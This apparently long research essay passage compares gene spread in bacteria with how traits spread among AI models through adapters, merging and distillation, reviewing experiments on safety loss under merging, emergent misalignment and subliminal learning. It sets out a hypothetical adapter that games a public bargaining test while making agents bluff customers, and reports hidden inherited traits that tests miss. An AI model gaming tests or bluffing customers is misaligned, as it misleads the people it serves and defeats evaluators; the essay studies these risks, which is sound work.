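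Viruses may explain how single genes can sweep through a bacterial population even where recombination is rare. *Gene-specific selective sweeps in bacteria and archaea caused by negative frequency-dependent selection* (Takeuchi, Cordero and colleagues, 2015) presents a model in which viruses attack whichever type of bacterium is most common. One version has 1,024 types, so each makes up only about a thousandth of the population. A cell with a useful new gene can multiply until its type is common enough for viruses to attack, and then the type stops spreading. The gene can reach the other types only by recombination. This mechanism works only if at least two places in the genome affect which viruses can infect the cell.

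Studies of human gut bacteria have found both kinds of sweep. *Gene-specific selective sweeps are pervasive across human gut microbiomes* (Wolff and Garud, 2025) found 309 gene-specific sweeps in 16 species. *Genome-wide sweeps create ecological units in the human gut microbiome* (Yu, Strachan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 124 genome-wide sweeps in 66 species-level groups. Groups with genome-wide sweeps did not recombine significantly less than groups without them, and among harmless gut bacteria the sweeps occurred across a roughly 400-fold range of recombination rates. Frequent recombination makes gene-specific sweeps possible, but strong enough selection can still spread a whole genome. *Rethinking evolutionary inference in metagenomic time series* says that gene-specific sweeps seem to be more common in nature, though biologists still debate the proportions.

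Wolff and Garud found their sweeps by looking for harmful mutations that had become common. Most mutations that alter a protein are harmful, so they usually stay rare, but a few happen to lie next to a useful gene and spread with it into new strains. A piece of DNA can therefore spread because of one useful effect while carrying harmful ones that selection would otherwise remove.

### Plasmids that kill the cells that lose them

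Some genes on plasmids spread by harming their hosts. The toxin–antitoxin pairs mentioned earlier are the clearest case, and biologists know in some detail how one of them, called *ccd*, works:

1. While a cell has the plasmid, it keeps making a toxin and an antitoxin, which binds the toxin and makes it harmless.
2. The cell divides, and by accident one daughter gets no plasmid. She inherits some of both proteins but cannot make more of either.
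3. An enzyme in the daughter breaks down the antitoxin, while the toxin lasts longer.
4. The free toxin disables gyrase, an enzyme that handles DNA, and the daughter's chromosome breaks. She dies unless she can repair it.

Gerdes, Rasmussen and Molin first reported this kind of killing, for a different pair, in *Unique type of plasmid maintenance function* (1986). Some biologists doubted it for decades. *Post-segregational Killing and Phage Inhibition Are Not Mediated by Cell Death* argues that the early work gave little evidence of death at the toxin levels cells normally produce.

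Fraikin and Van Melderen (2024), in *Single-cell evidence for plasmid addiction mediated by toxin–antitoxin systems*, observed plasmid addiction under a microscope. They labelled the plasmid with a fluorescent marker and followed about 30,000 cell divisions with the toxin–antitoxin pair *ccd* and a similar number without it. Daughter cells lost the plasmid 31 times with *ccd* and 29 times without, so *ccd* does not prevent the loss. They then used an enzyme to destroy the plasmid in every cell. The cells divided normally for two hours before most of them stopped. Of 41 cells that lost a plasmid with *ccd*, 22 died and 19 recovered. In a separate test with a plasmid that cells lose easily, 66 per cent of cells still had it after 40 generations when it carried *ccd*, compared with 11 per cent when it did not.

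Forcing every cell to lose its plasmid is artificial, but the cells made the toxin at ordinary levels from its own genes, which answers the main objection. Six other toxin-antitoxin pairs killed more reliably than *ccd*, with survival ranging from about 4 per cent of cells for the mildest to about 0.01 per cent for the harshest.

As *A mathematician's guide to plasmids* points out, a daughter cell without the plasmid lacks it whether the cell lives or dies. Killing the cell therefore helps the plasmid only if cells that carry the plasmid get the food the dead cell would have eaten, or if the death removes a competitor. *Selection for Plasmid Post-Segregational Killing Depends on Multiple Infection* (Cooper and Heinemann, 2005) stresses competition between plasmids that infect the same cell. Suppose a cell holds two incompatible plasmids, only one of which has a toxin–antitoxin pair, and each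 daughter inherits a different one. The daughter without the pair dies, along with the rival plasmid it carries. The plasmid with the pair still has a host, but the mother cell has one living daughter instead of two.

*The combination of active partitioning and toxin-antitoxin systems is most advantageous* describes experiments that measure plasmid success directly by making two plasmids compete inside the same hosts. When a stable variant competed with an unstable one, the stable variant came to dominate most of the populations. Measuring only how fast the hosts grow would not detect this competition.

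Gene sharing can therefore move selfishness from the cell to the gene. A bacterium may make public goods for its neighbours while carrying a plasmid that kills daughter cells that don't inherit it. An ordinary AI adapter contains nothing like a toxin, but if a company has tuned its prompts and other adapters to work with it, removing it may stop them from working properly. The company may then keep the adapter even after a better one appears.

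### Genes, populations and songs

Philosophers and biologists disagree about how to describe such cases. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins argued that selection ultimately favours or eliminates replicators, meaning anything that gets copied. He later called a replicator "active" if its own nature affects its chance of being copied. For Dawkins, a gene is any stretch of DNA that stays intact for enough generations to be selected, so its size depends on recombination. It may be a small patch of the genome in *Vibrio*, but it is the entire genome in an organism that never recombines. Horizontal transfer causes no difficulty for this view, because a gene that enters another species has only changed its vehicle, the organism that carries it.

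Dawkins argued that even an asexual stick insect is not itself a replicator, because an insect that loses a leg still has offspring with six. An AI model would pass this test, because if its developer damages some of its weights and then copies the file, the copies have the same damage.

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution can occur without replicators, in any population that meets conditions like Lewontin's. Offspring may resemble their parents only loosely, but the parents must be identifiable. Heavy gene transfer makes parentage less clear for cells. A bacterium still has one parent cell, but that parent may explain only some of its traits, so the cells become a less clear case of a Darwinian population. The plasmids inside them can be a clearer one. Godfrey-Smith calls reproducers such as genes and viruses "scaffolded" because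 they depend on outside machinery to copy them. An adapter that people copy from a website fits this description well.

The biochemist W. Ford Doolittle moves further away from genes than Godfrey-Smith does. In work with Andrew Inkpen and Austin Booth in 2017 and 2018, he proposed that recurring processes can be units of selection, under the slogan "it's the song, not the singer". One of his examples is the nitrogen cycle, in which different microbes convert nitrogen from one chemical form to another. If the species that performs one step dies out, another can take its place, perhaps after acquiring the necessary genes, and the cycle continues. The cycle's existence favors any organism that can perform a step. Horizontal transfer helps new species take over steps, but no particular gene has to survive, because unrelated genes may do the same job.

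The main objection is that a nitrogen cycle has no offspring, so by Godfrey-Smith's standard it cannot belong to a Darwinian population, however long it lasts. Doolittle replies in effect that persisting and recurring are enough for natural selection. Even if he is wrong to call it that, his point that a function can outlast every gene that performs it still holds.

In papers from 1998 and 2002, the microbiologist Carl Woese argued that early life had no clear lineages. He thought the first cells were so simple and loosely organised that foreign parts fitted easily, and cells exchanged most of their genes. In his account, innovations spread through the whole community, which evolved as a unit. As the parts of cells came to depend on one another, foreign parts fitted less well. Cells then crossed what Woese called the Darwinian threshold, after which separate lineages could form. The hypothesis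 is hard to test because it concerns events several billion years ago. However, simulations that Woese published with Kalin Vetsigian and Nigel Goldenfeld in 2006 suggest that gene sharing could help explain why nearly all life uses the same genetic code.

Woese's hypothesis of communal evolution does not imply that the community's members helped one another, so it does not by itself show that AI models that share everything would improve together. Even before there were lineages, a gene that was copied without doing anything useful could have spread through the community. Dawkins's question about which pieces spread, and why, therefore applies both before and after the threshold.

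### Candidate units for AI

A unit of selection in AI could be as large as a company or as small as a habit. The table compares the candidates by whether anyone copies them, whether they come in different versions, and whether each one's own spread depends on its effects. The answers are judgements about how AI development works now, and some would change if practice changed.

| Candidate | Do people or programs copy it? | Does it vary? | Does its own spread depend on its effects? |
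| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model | Yes, exactly as a file, or partly through merging | Yes | Yes, when people choose between complete models |
| Adapter | Yes, exactly, but mostly within one model family | Yes | Yes, when people choose it for what it adds |
| Training dataset | Yes, often with edits | Yes | Yes, but only through the models trained on it |
| Learned habit | Only indirectly, through weights or training examples | Yes | Sometimes; it may be a passenger |
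| Family of models | Rarely as a whole | Yes, but there are few families | Partly; a family can grow without producing new families |
| Developer | Rarely, though rivals imitate parts of it | Yes | Its survival does, but it seldom has offspring |

The last question is the hardest because things that spread together are easy to confuse. One way to answer it is to imagine changing only the candidate. If a company could remove an agent's habit of bluffing without changing how often others copy the agent, then the habit's spread does not depend on its effects. The habit is a passenger that spreads with the rest of the agent, like the harmful mutations next to a useful gene.

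A dataset spreads more slowly than an adapter because someone has to train a model on it before it has any effect. But it can last longer, because developers can train a new base model on it even if that model makes every old adapter useless. If the dataset contains examples of a selfish habit, the habit can return in each generation of models even when no weights survive.

Model families and developers mostly don't qualify as units of selection because they rarely produce offspring. A successful family gains members, as a successful species does, and a successful company gains customers. Selection can remove whole families or companies, as it removed groups of mice whose males were sterile. But it can build up complex traits at that level only if many families or companies produce others like themselves, and there are few of either.

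A whole model and an adapter both pass all three tests. Which matters more depends on how often the adapter changes hosts before its hosts disappear. If a company keeps an agent for a year and never changes its parts, the agent's success determines the success of everything in it. If the company swaps adapters every month, an adapter can succeed even when the agents carrying it soon fail. Biologists make the same comparison between recombination and selection, and the evidence from gut bacteria suggests that the answer will vary by case. Even in a market where adapters move freely, very strong selection for one complete model could still produce the equivalent of a genome-wide sweep.

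### An adapter that does well on a test

Suppose many developers build AI agents by merging published models and adapters, which they choose based on scores on a popular public test of bargaining skill. One adapter raises the score because its maker trained it on questions much like those in the test. The adapter also makes agents bluff, which the test does not measure.

In each round, every developer looks at two published agents picked at random and copies the one with the higher score. The developer keeps that agent's copy of the adapter at full strength, if it has one, but changes many of its other parts. An agent with the adapter beats one without it 70 per cent of the time. If the adapter's current share of agents is *p*, its share in the next round is

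*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.7 = *p* + 0.4*p*(1 − *p*)

An adapter in 10 per cent of agents spreads to 13.6 per cent after one round. Starting from 1 per cent, it passes half in the 14th round and reaches 99 per cent in the 23rd. The agents may still differ in most other ways by then, as the *Vibrio* strains do, so a buyer who compares agents from several companies may see their differences and miss the adapter they share.

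The adapter passes the three tests. Developers copy it, other agents lack it or have different adapters, and it spreads because it raises scores. The bluffing spreads with the adapter but is not what selection favours. An honest version with the same effect on scores would also win 70 per cent of the time and spread just as fast, while a version that bluffed without raising scores would win half the time and keep about the same share.

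Suppose developers withdraw some agents with the adapter because customers complain about the bluffing. While the adapter is rare, the number of agents with it multiplies by about 1.4 each round, so developers would have to withdraw about 29 per cent of them per round to stop it spreading. This is the earlier trade-off between gains from transfer and harm to the host, and here the gain comes from the test.

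Dawkins would call the adapter an active replicator, and Godfrey-Smith could treat the adapters as a Darwinian population whose members rely on developers to copy them. Doolittle's view suggests changing the test rather than banning the adapter. If developers only banned this adapter, someone could train another on similar questions, perhaps for a different base model, and it might do the same job without sharing any weights with the first. Changing the test would remove the reward for both.

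The original test could just as easily have spread an adapter that cooperated with other agents at the customers' expense. If the test measured honesty toward customers, that honesty would help an adapter spread.

### Could humans become part of the unit?

None of these candidate units includes humans, except as people who work for developers. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have asked whether people and AI could become parts of one evolutionary individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of their article, compares this to the merger of two microbes that produced the first complex cell. After that merger, the microbes' descendants came to reproduce together instead of separately.

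The crucial step is for AI and its users to reproduce together. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, follows Godfrey-Smith in requiring that the combination itself vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, so heavy use of AI is not enough. Rainey says current large language models have "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update them but they do not reproduce independently. That description fits a model that one company runs and updates better than an open model with thousands of modified versions, though no open model yet reproduces jointly with its users either.

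Rainey describes two ways this could change. AI systems that copy themselves might form lasting partnerships with people, as separate species do in symbiosis. Or society might adopt a rule that each child receives an AI derived from the ones its parents used. The second case requires no change to human DNA and no AI that copies itself. Families with different AIs would have different numbers of children. Those children would inherit both their parents' genes and an AI derived from their parents' AIs, so selection could act on the human and the AI together.

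Companies might become units of selection in a similar way. They compete, but they rarely have offspring. Rainey suggests that if a company's routines and accumulated knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and form a descendant company that resembled its parent. Selection would then favour companies that reliably produced others like themselves, and those companies would probably train and keep the people who complied with the AI's routines.

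If humans did belong to the unit of selection, the argument that relatedness cannot protect them would be somewhat weaker. An AI that could reach the next generation only through one family would do badly if that family died out, even though its weights and the family's genes had nothing in common. Selection would therefore favour AIs that helped the family have and raise children, but not necessarily AIs that made the family happy or left it free to choose.

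The complex cell is a mixed precedent. One microbial ancestor gave rise to its nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less alarmed, saying in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since earlier transitions also reduced the parts' autonomy and produced more complex and stable forms of life. But stability for the whole can be bad for a part, and humans, unlike mitochondria, have interests of their own.

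Rainey and Hochberg count people's growing dependence on AI for memory and decisions as an early sign of such a transition, but dependence is weak evidence of a shared interest. A bacterium whose plasmid carries a toxin–antitoxin pair depends on that plasmid because losing it may be fatal, yet the bacterium might have done better if it had never acquired the plasmid.

When AIs can exchange parts, a part is less likely to share the fate of the family that uses it. An AI that passes only from parents to children can spread only if the family has children, but an adapter that anyone can download can spread even if it doesn't. A human generation lasts at least 25 years, long enough for a household that changed adapters every month to go through about 300 of them. Selection among adapters would therefore act far faster than selection among families, and an adapter could spread through millions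 of households before its effect on any family's children became visible.

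## Experiments on merging and distilling models: what is inherited

Copying an adapter file leaves the adapter unchanged, but merging and distillation alter what they pass on, so whether a trait can spread through them depends on how much of it survives each merge or distillation. Most experiments track skills such as arithmetic, because a program can check the answers. Fewer track dispositions, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which are closer to what selection arguments are about.

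### How much of one parent's skill survives

Gilestro reports the fullest set of experiments. The first is a simulation in which a model's knowledge is only a list of items, such as facts, skills or habits, each with a frequency. The simulation makes a child by sampling the parent's outputs and setting the child's frequencies to match the sample. Rare items disappear by chance, and an item lost from every model cannot come back.

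Adding real data to each generation's sample slows the loss of diversity (the chance that two random items differ). If a child trains on *m* real examples and a much larger number of its parent's outputs, diversity settles at about 2*m*/(2*m* + 1) of its level in the real data. One real example per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95 per cent, however many outputs the parent supplies. The same arithmetic applies to unwanted behaviour. Gilestro cites an experiment in which about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on twenty times more data. A developer therefore can't assume that a few examples of a selfish habit will have no effect in a large training set.

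Training a model on a mixture of several teachers' answers, instead of on one teacher picked at random, makes it more likely to encounter a habit that one teacher shows often, although the other teachers' answers dilute the habit. The chance of encountering a rare habit barely changes. In an invented example, a child model trains on 1,000 answers, and one of four possible teachers bluffs in one answer out of 10,000. If all the answers come from one teacher picked at random, the chance that they include a bluff is about 2.4 per cent. If they come equally from all four, it is about 2.5 per cent, because the bluffing teacher is always included but supplies only a quarter of the answers. If that teacher instead bluffs once in every 100 answers, the chance is 25 per cent with one random teacher and 92 per cent with the mixture.

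This result concerns training on outputs, and it applies to averaged weights only by analogy. Averaging *N* parents does shrink a change found in only one of them to 1/*N* of its size, which is the dilution in Jenkin's objection. To test how this affects real skills, Gilestro trained three specialist adapters on one base model, for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic. With a base of half a billion parameters, the merged model scored 0.65 overall, compared with 0.59 for the best specialist. With 7 billion parameters, the scores were 0.87 and 0.81. Biologists call this advantage of mixing the Fisher–Muller effect, in which useful variants that arose in separate lines come together in one descendant instead of competing until one is lost.

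The advantage disappeared on harder tasks. At 7 billion parameters, the average of the specialists scored 0.41, the same as the best specialist. Routing, which keeps every specialist intact and sends each question to the right one, scored 0.50. Gilestro attributes this to dilution, which he argues does little harm when the base model can nearly do the task already but a lot when the skill depends on the adapter. Developers who need difficult skills therefore have a reason to keep adapters whole, which also preserves any habits that come with them.

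### Six generations of merging

Gilestro then ran three lineages of adapters for six generations on a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each generation, Gilestro trained each lineage on 300 examples of a new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. From the second generation on, the training also included 150 examples of skills the lineage already had. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so at first each had skills that the others lacked. Gilestro compared several merging rules, with three training runs for each.

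| Merging rule | Final accuracy over the six skills |
| --- | --- |
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the child beats the unchanged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge through generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |
| Merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 0.66 |
| Merge with another current lineage every time | 0.27 |

Compulsory merging did no harm for three generations, and then accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages that could decline a merge had an early lead over those that never merged, 0.68 to 0.60, because they picked up their partners' skills sooner. Their refusal rate then rose from 44 per cent to 100 per cent, so the population stopped exchanging weights.

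This matters for the selection argument because it shows one way for models to end up as the separate competitors that Hendrycks describes, even when they are free to merge. But continued merging had little benefit in this experiment, because every lineage was going to learn every skill and merging eventually added nothing new. A single adapter taught all six skills reached the same 0.80. In a market where new skills keep appearing, merging might repeatedly regain its early advantage.

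Gilestro also tried replacing the worst lineage with a copy of the best after every generation. This raised average performance early on but hardly changed the final scores.

### What stops two models from merging

Gilestro found that merges were damaged by conflicting conventions, meaning that the parent models answered the same kind of question in different ways, such as "yes/no" in one and "1/2" in the other. Drift between the parents, the usual explanation for a failed merge, did no damage on its own.

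Small image classifiers show most clearly that contradictory training harms a merged network more than long separate training does. When two networks learned the same task from different random starting weights, averaging their weights worked almost perfectly once a program had matched up their units. Matching didn't help networks that had learned contradictory labels for the same images, and their average was useless. As Gilestro raised the share of contradictory labels, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03. Other pairs learned different classes with no contradictions, for up to 6.4 times as long as the original training. Each network forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 alone, but their average scored about 0.955 however long they had trained apart.

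Language models behaved similarly. Gilestro trained pairs of them to sort lists in opposite directions when the question didn't specify one. At full conflict, the merged models scored between 0.02 and 0.16 on these questions, while each parent scored about 0.24. Models trained on separate skills merged better the longer they trained.

Conflict between skills explains only part of the six-generation collapse. Two of the six skills had conflicting answer conventions, and in one version of the experiment the lineages encountered that pair only in the last two generations. Compulsory merging still failed from the fourth generation. Conflict affected the size of each merge's error, but the timing of the collapse depended on either the age of the adapters or the number of skills they held. Both grew with each generation, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

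A developer can estimate the danger in advance by asking both parents the same questions and counting disagreements. Over 39 pairs of adapters, this count had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the loss from merging. The similarity of the parents' weight changes was a less reliable guide. Its correlation with the loss fell from 0.60 to 0.03 when Gilestro added pairs that shared training questions without conflicting. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026), by contrast, reports that across all 2,415 pairs of 70 image classifiers, merging improved performance mainly when the weight changes were well aligned. Weight similarity may mean something different there, because those classifiers had all learned the same task with different training settings, whereas Gilestro's specialists mostly had different things to contribute.

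Honesty and bluffing look like conflicting conventions. If a shipper asks whether a price is the carrier's lowest, a merged agent can't both tell the truth like one parent and bluff like the other. Based on Gilestro's results, its answers to such questions would be unreliable, while the rest of its bargaining could merge well. If those questions are a small part of its work, the problem may not show in its overall score.

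The barriers to merging models partly resemble those between bacterial species. When a bacterium splices foreign DNA into its chromosome, its enzymes need stretches of that DNA to closely match its own, so such exchange becomes rarer as species diverge. The nearest equivalent for models is a difference in base model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that merging models from different bases requires aligning their neurons first. Software can sometimes align them, but a bacterium can't rearrange its genome to suit a donor. Many bacteria also have enzymes that cut up unfamiliar DNA. A model has no such defence of its own, so a developer has to test the merged model and reject bad results.

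The conflict between conventions resembles two sets of genes that work separately but fail in the same cell. Gilestro compares a failed merge to a sterile mule. Distillation, which transfers no weights, avoids most of these barriers.

### Do dispositions merge as skills do?

None of Gilestro's experiments measured selfish behaviour. The language models answered test questions on their own, with no rival to exploit or customer to mislead. The closest evidence comes from safety research, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests or avoid toxic text.

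In "One bad model spoils the bunch" (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result unsafe. Later work shows that good dispositions can also be lost. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports tests of models trained to follow instructions and then averaged with their own base models. As the base model's share increased, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell toward those of the base, while scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed.

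Developers can use the same dilution to restore safety. Fine-tuning a model for a new task often weakens its safety training. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning recovered much of the lost safety and also improved task performance. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) describes making models specialized in medicine and finance safer by adding the weight changes from safety training, with little or no loss of expertise.

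*Fuse to Forget* (2023) tested whether merged models keep their parents' shortcuts, which are rules of thumb that work on the training examples without solving the real task. Merged models tended to forget a shortcut that only one parent had, but they kept the skills and shortcuts that all the parents shared. Merging more models increased the forgetting. On this evidence, a selfish habit found in only one parent should fade, while a habit that every parent got from a shared base model or dataset should remain.

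But one parent's disposition can also survive almost intact while the other's disappears. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter model, one to refuse harmful requests and the other to grade how harmful a request was on a four-point scale. Before merging, the first refused 88 per cent of harmful requests and the second graded 77 per cent of requests correctly. They then merged the two with equal weight, using four standard methods. The merged models still refused between 81 and 85 per cent of harmful requests, but none graded more than 12.9 per cent correctly, which is worse than guessing.

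The weight changes for refusal and grading were almost unrelated in direction, not opposed, but those for refusal were four to five times larger in every layer. Even after an equal average halves them, the refusal changes are larger than the full grading changes. Choudhary and colleagues had also used far more examples to teach refusal, so they repeated the experiment with equal numbers. Three of the four methods still lost the ability to grade, but the fourth now kept more of it and lost most of the refusal. The difference in size therefore seems to be an important part of the explanation, though the experiment covered only one pair of dispositions in one small model.

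If the size of weight changes matters generally, a trait can be more likely to survive merging just because it came with larger changes. A developer who trained a bluffing agent for longer than the other agents in the merge might accidentally give bluffing this advantage.

Merging may also affect a broad disposition differently from the narrow habit that a model was trained on. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) asks whether merging weakens the narrow habit and the broad misbehaviour together. It notes that researchers have studied merging as a way to control misalignment much less than they have studied other methods, although developers merge models more often than they use those methods. If the two weaken at different rates, a test for the narrow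 habit could be misleading about the broad misbehaviour.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can acquire a disposition from its teacher even when its training data never display it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. The standard experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe it, has five steps:

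1. An experimenter gives a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A student built on the same base model trains on the remaining lists.
5. The experimenter asks the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A student may also acquire misaligned behaviour from data that contain none, as *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) explains.

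The size of the effect varies widely in follow-up experiments. Nief and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 20.8 per cent with an adapter of rank 8 (rank is the narrow dimension of the adapter's two tables), 50.4 per cent at rank 32, and near 10 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, and nearly disappeared when they removed the model's usual opening instruction before asking about animals. They conclude that the effect is a fragile by-product of training with adapters. This is not very reassuring, because models are commonly exchanged as adapters.

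The main explanation for the effect is that the teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher's trait and its number lists both come from the same change to those weights, so a student that learns to imitate the lists tends to move in the same direction and acquire some of the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, very small training step, showing that imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the goal the teacher trained on. Their attempts to pass traits between different base models mostly failed.

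*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which kinds of common ancestry matter. The experiments used small open models whose developers had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. Each student learned from a teacher with a favourite animal, and control students learned from teachers without one. The table gives the share of runs in which a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the typical size of the increase in those runs.

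| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

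Shared ancestry is therefore not necessary, but transfer is much weaker without it. The percentages cover many combinations of training settings, so they don't show how often the effect would occur in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so it doesn't always require adapters. Some versions of a model passed on preferences well but acquired them poorly, and others did the reverse. A lineage could therefore affect its rivals' dispositions more than those rivals affect its own.

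Number lists are unusual training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits can pass between different models more easily when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as they usually do in commercial distillation. Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer with less training when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word, a method that developers increasingly use.

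Hidden traits can also last for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for owls, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on number lists it generated. They trained each new copy on the previous copy's lists for ten generations. The first teacher named the owl in every answer, the next generation in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. The untrained base model never named it. If the rate had halved at each generation, it would have fallen below 0.1 per cent by the tenth. However, a trait can persist more easily in these lineages than in one whose models are repeatedly combined with others that lack it.

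Vo and colleagues ran three lineages, and chose two of them because their teachers produced plenty of usable number lists. Among teachers trained in the same way, the share of lists that passed the filter was 1.5 per cent for one and 96.5 per cent for another. The study's results therefore describe favourable cases. The researchers leave open what happens when a student learns from several lineages at once, as it would in a market with exchange.

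They also found that tests can miss an inherited trait, which is more troubling for anyone who selects models by testing them. When they removed the usual opening instruction, the tenth-generation models never named the owl, but their internal activity was still shifted in the first teacher's direction on every question. Adding that shift to the untrained base model made it name the owl in about 19 per cent of answers, even without the instruction. A buyer who tested the models only without the instruction would have found nothing, and could have trained further models from them.

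*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studies behaviour closer to selfishness than a preference for owls is. It examines AI agents that learn from records of another agent's actions, and concludes that they can pick up unsafe behaviour despite safety measures applied to the training data, even when nobody intends it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines 30 traits at a time and finds that related traits tend to transfer together, so a test for the teacher's known fault might miss a similar one in the student.

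### Choosing partners

Developers who merge models seldom pick partners at random. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) introduces M2N2, a method from Sakana AI that chooses partners automatically. It is designed to improve a pool of models while preserving variety among them.

In M2N2, models compete for points on test questions. Each question has a limited number of points, which are split among the models in proportion to their scores on it. If a question is worth one point and five models solve it, each gets a fifth of a point, but if only one model solves it, that model gets the whole point. A model with a rare ability can therefore survive in the pool despite a mediocre overall score. M2N2 picks the first parent for a merge by its points, then uses an "attraction" score to favour a second parent that does well where the first does badly,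 with extra credit for questions that few models can solve. The merged model enters the pool if it beats the worst model there.

Abrantes and colleagues used the method to combine a specialist in mathematics with one in online shopping. The mathematics specialist scored 74.2 on a mathematics test and 0 on a shopping test, while the shopping specialist scored 6.3 and 88.9. The merged model scored 40.2 in mathematics and 86.8 in shopping, an average of 63.5. A simpler evolutionary method with neither competition nor attraction averaged 60.1. Attraction contributed little on its own, since removing it lowered the average only to 63.0, a difference within the variation between runs. The merged model lost almost half of the mathematics specialist's score, so selecting partners and children carefully did not prevent dilution.

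Unscored traits can survive selective merging. In an experiment with image generators, researchers scored the merged models only on Japanese prompts, but the resulting model could still handle English prompts, as most of its parents could. This fits the finding in *Fuse to Forget* that shared knowledge survives merging. A selfish habit common to most parents could therefore persist through many rounds of selection for something else.

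M2N2's way of choosing partners would not make competitors less selfish toward one another. In the earlier calculations, merging favoured cooperation when models merged with the same partners they competed against. In M2N2, models compete most directly when they solve the same questions, but attraction favours partners that solve different ones. A freight company using the method might merge its bargaining agent with a customer-service agent instead of its main rival's bargaining agent, which would make its agent more like models it rarely deals with.

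Always merging the best models can also stall improvement. In their work on model kinship, Hu and colleagues followed the family trees of public merges based on Mistral-7B. Performance rose quickly and then levelled off, and by then the best models had become very similar. In a controlled experiment, repeatedly merging the top models stalled at an average score of 68.7 after the second generation. Adding a merge with a less similar partner raised the best score only slightly, to 69.1. Less similar partners were also risky, since two merges of only moderately similar models scored almost 4 points below their parents' average. Hu and colleagues compare the stagnation to inbreeding. For the selection argument, this means that a pool can lose the variation needed to remove a selfish habit as well as to improve a skill.

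Abrantes and colleagues suspect that models evolving together will stay compatible, because a model that can no longer merge will stop improving and die out. They have not tested this. In Gilestro's population, lineages that stopped merging did as well as any others because they could still learn new skills alone, which is a reason to doubt the prediction.

### A selfish trait held by one parent

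Suppose a developer merges an agent that bluffs with an honest agent that plans routes well. Bluffing and route planning each add 10 points on the developer's test, and the developer keeps the merged agent only if it outscores both parents. Merging halves each parent's weight changes. If this also halves their effects, the merged agent gains 5 points from each parent and only ties with them, so the developer keeps one of the parents unchanged. If 80 per cent of each effect remains, the merged agent gains 16 points and the developer keeps it, along with 80 per cent of the bluffing.

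Averaging therefore dilutes a rewarded trait least when developers have the most reason to average. If averaging dilutes the trait heavily, the merged model scores badly and a careful developer rejects it. This assumes that averaging affects bluffing as it affects a skill, which no experiment has tested directly. The results on refusal suggest that bluffing could instead survive almost intact or vanish, depending partly on the size of the weight changes that produce it.

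If bluffing adds nothing to the score, plain averaging with honest models should usually weaken it, and selection would not restore it. But it could persist if most of the parent models bluffed, or if the developer used routing or swapped whole adapters instead of averaging.

In distillation, a student trained on unfiltered records of successful negotiations will learn to bluff, even if its base model differs from its teacher's. Filtering out the bluffs removes these examples, but a student with the same base model as its teacher may still pick up some of the disposition to bluff. A developer who wants the bargaining skill without the bluffing would do better to filter the records and also train a student from another model family. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that much less of the disposition would then pass through the filtered records, though some still would.

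The same rules apply to an honest trait held by one parent. Averaging can dilute it, a developer who selects merges by score will keep it if it raises the score, and distillation can pass it on. In the safety results, dispositions that protect people faded when developers averaged a model that had them with a base model that lacked them, and returned when developers merged them back in.

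## Experiments in which agents evolve while exchanging parameters

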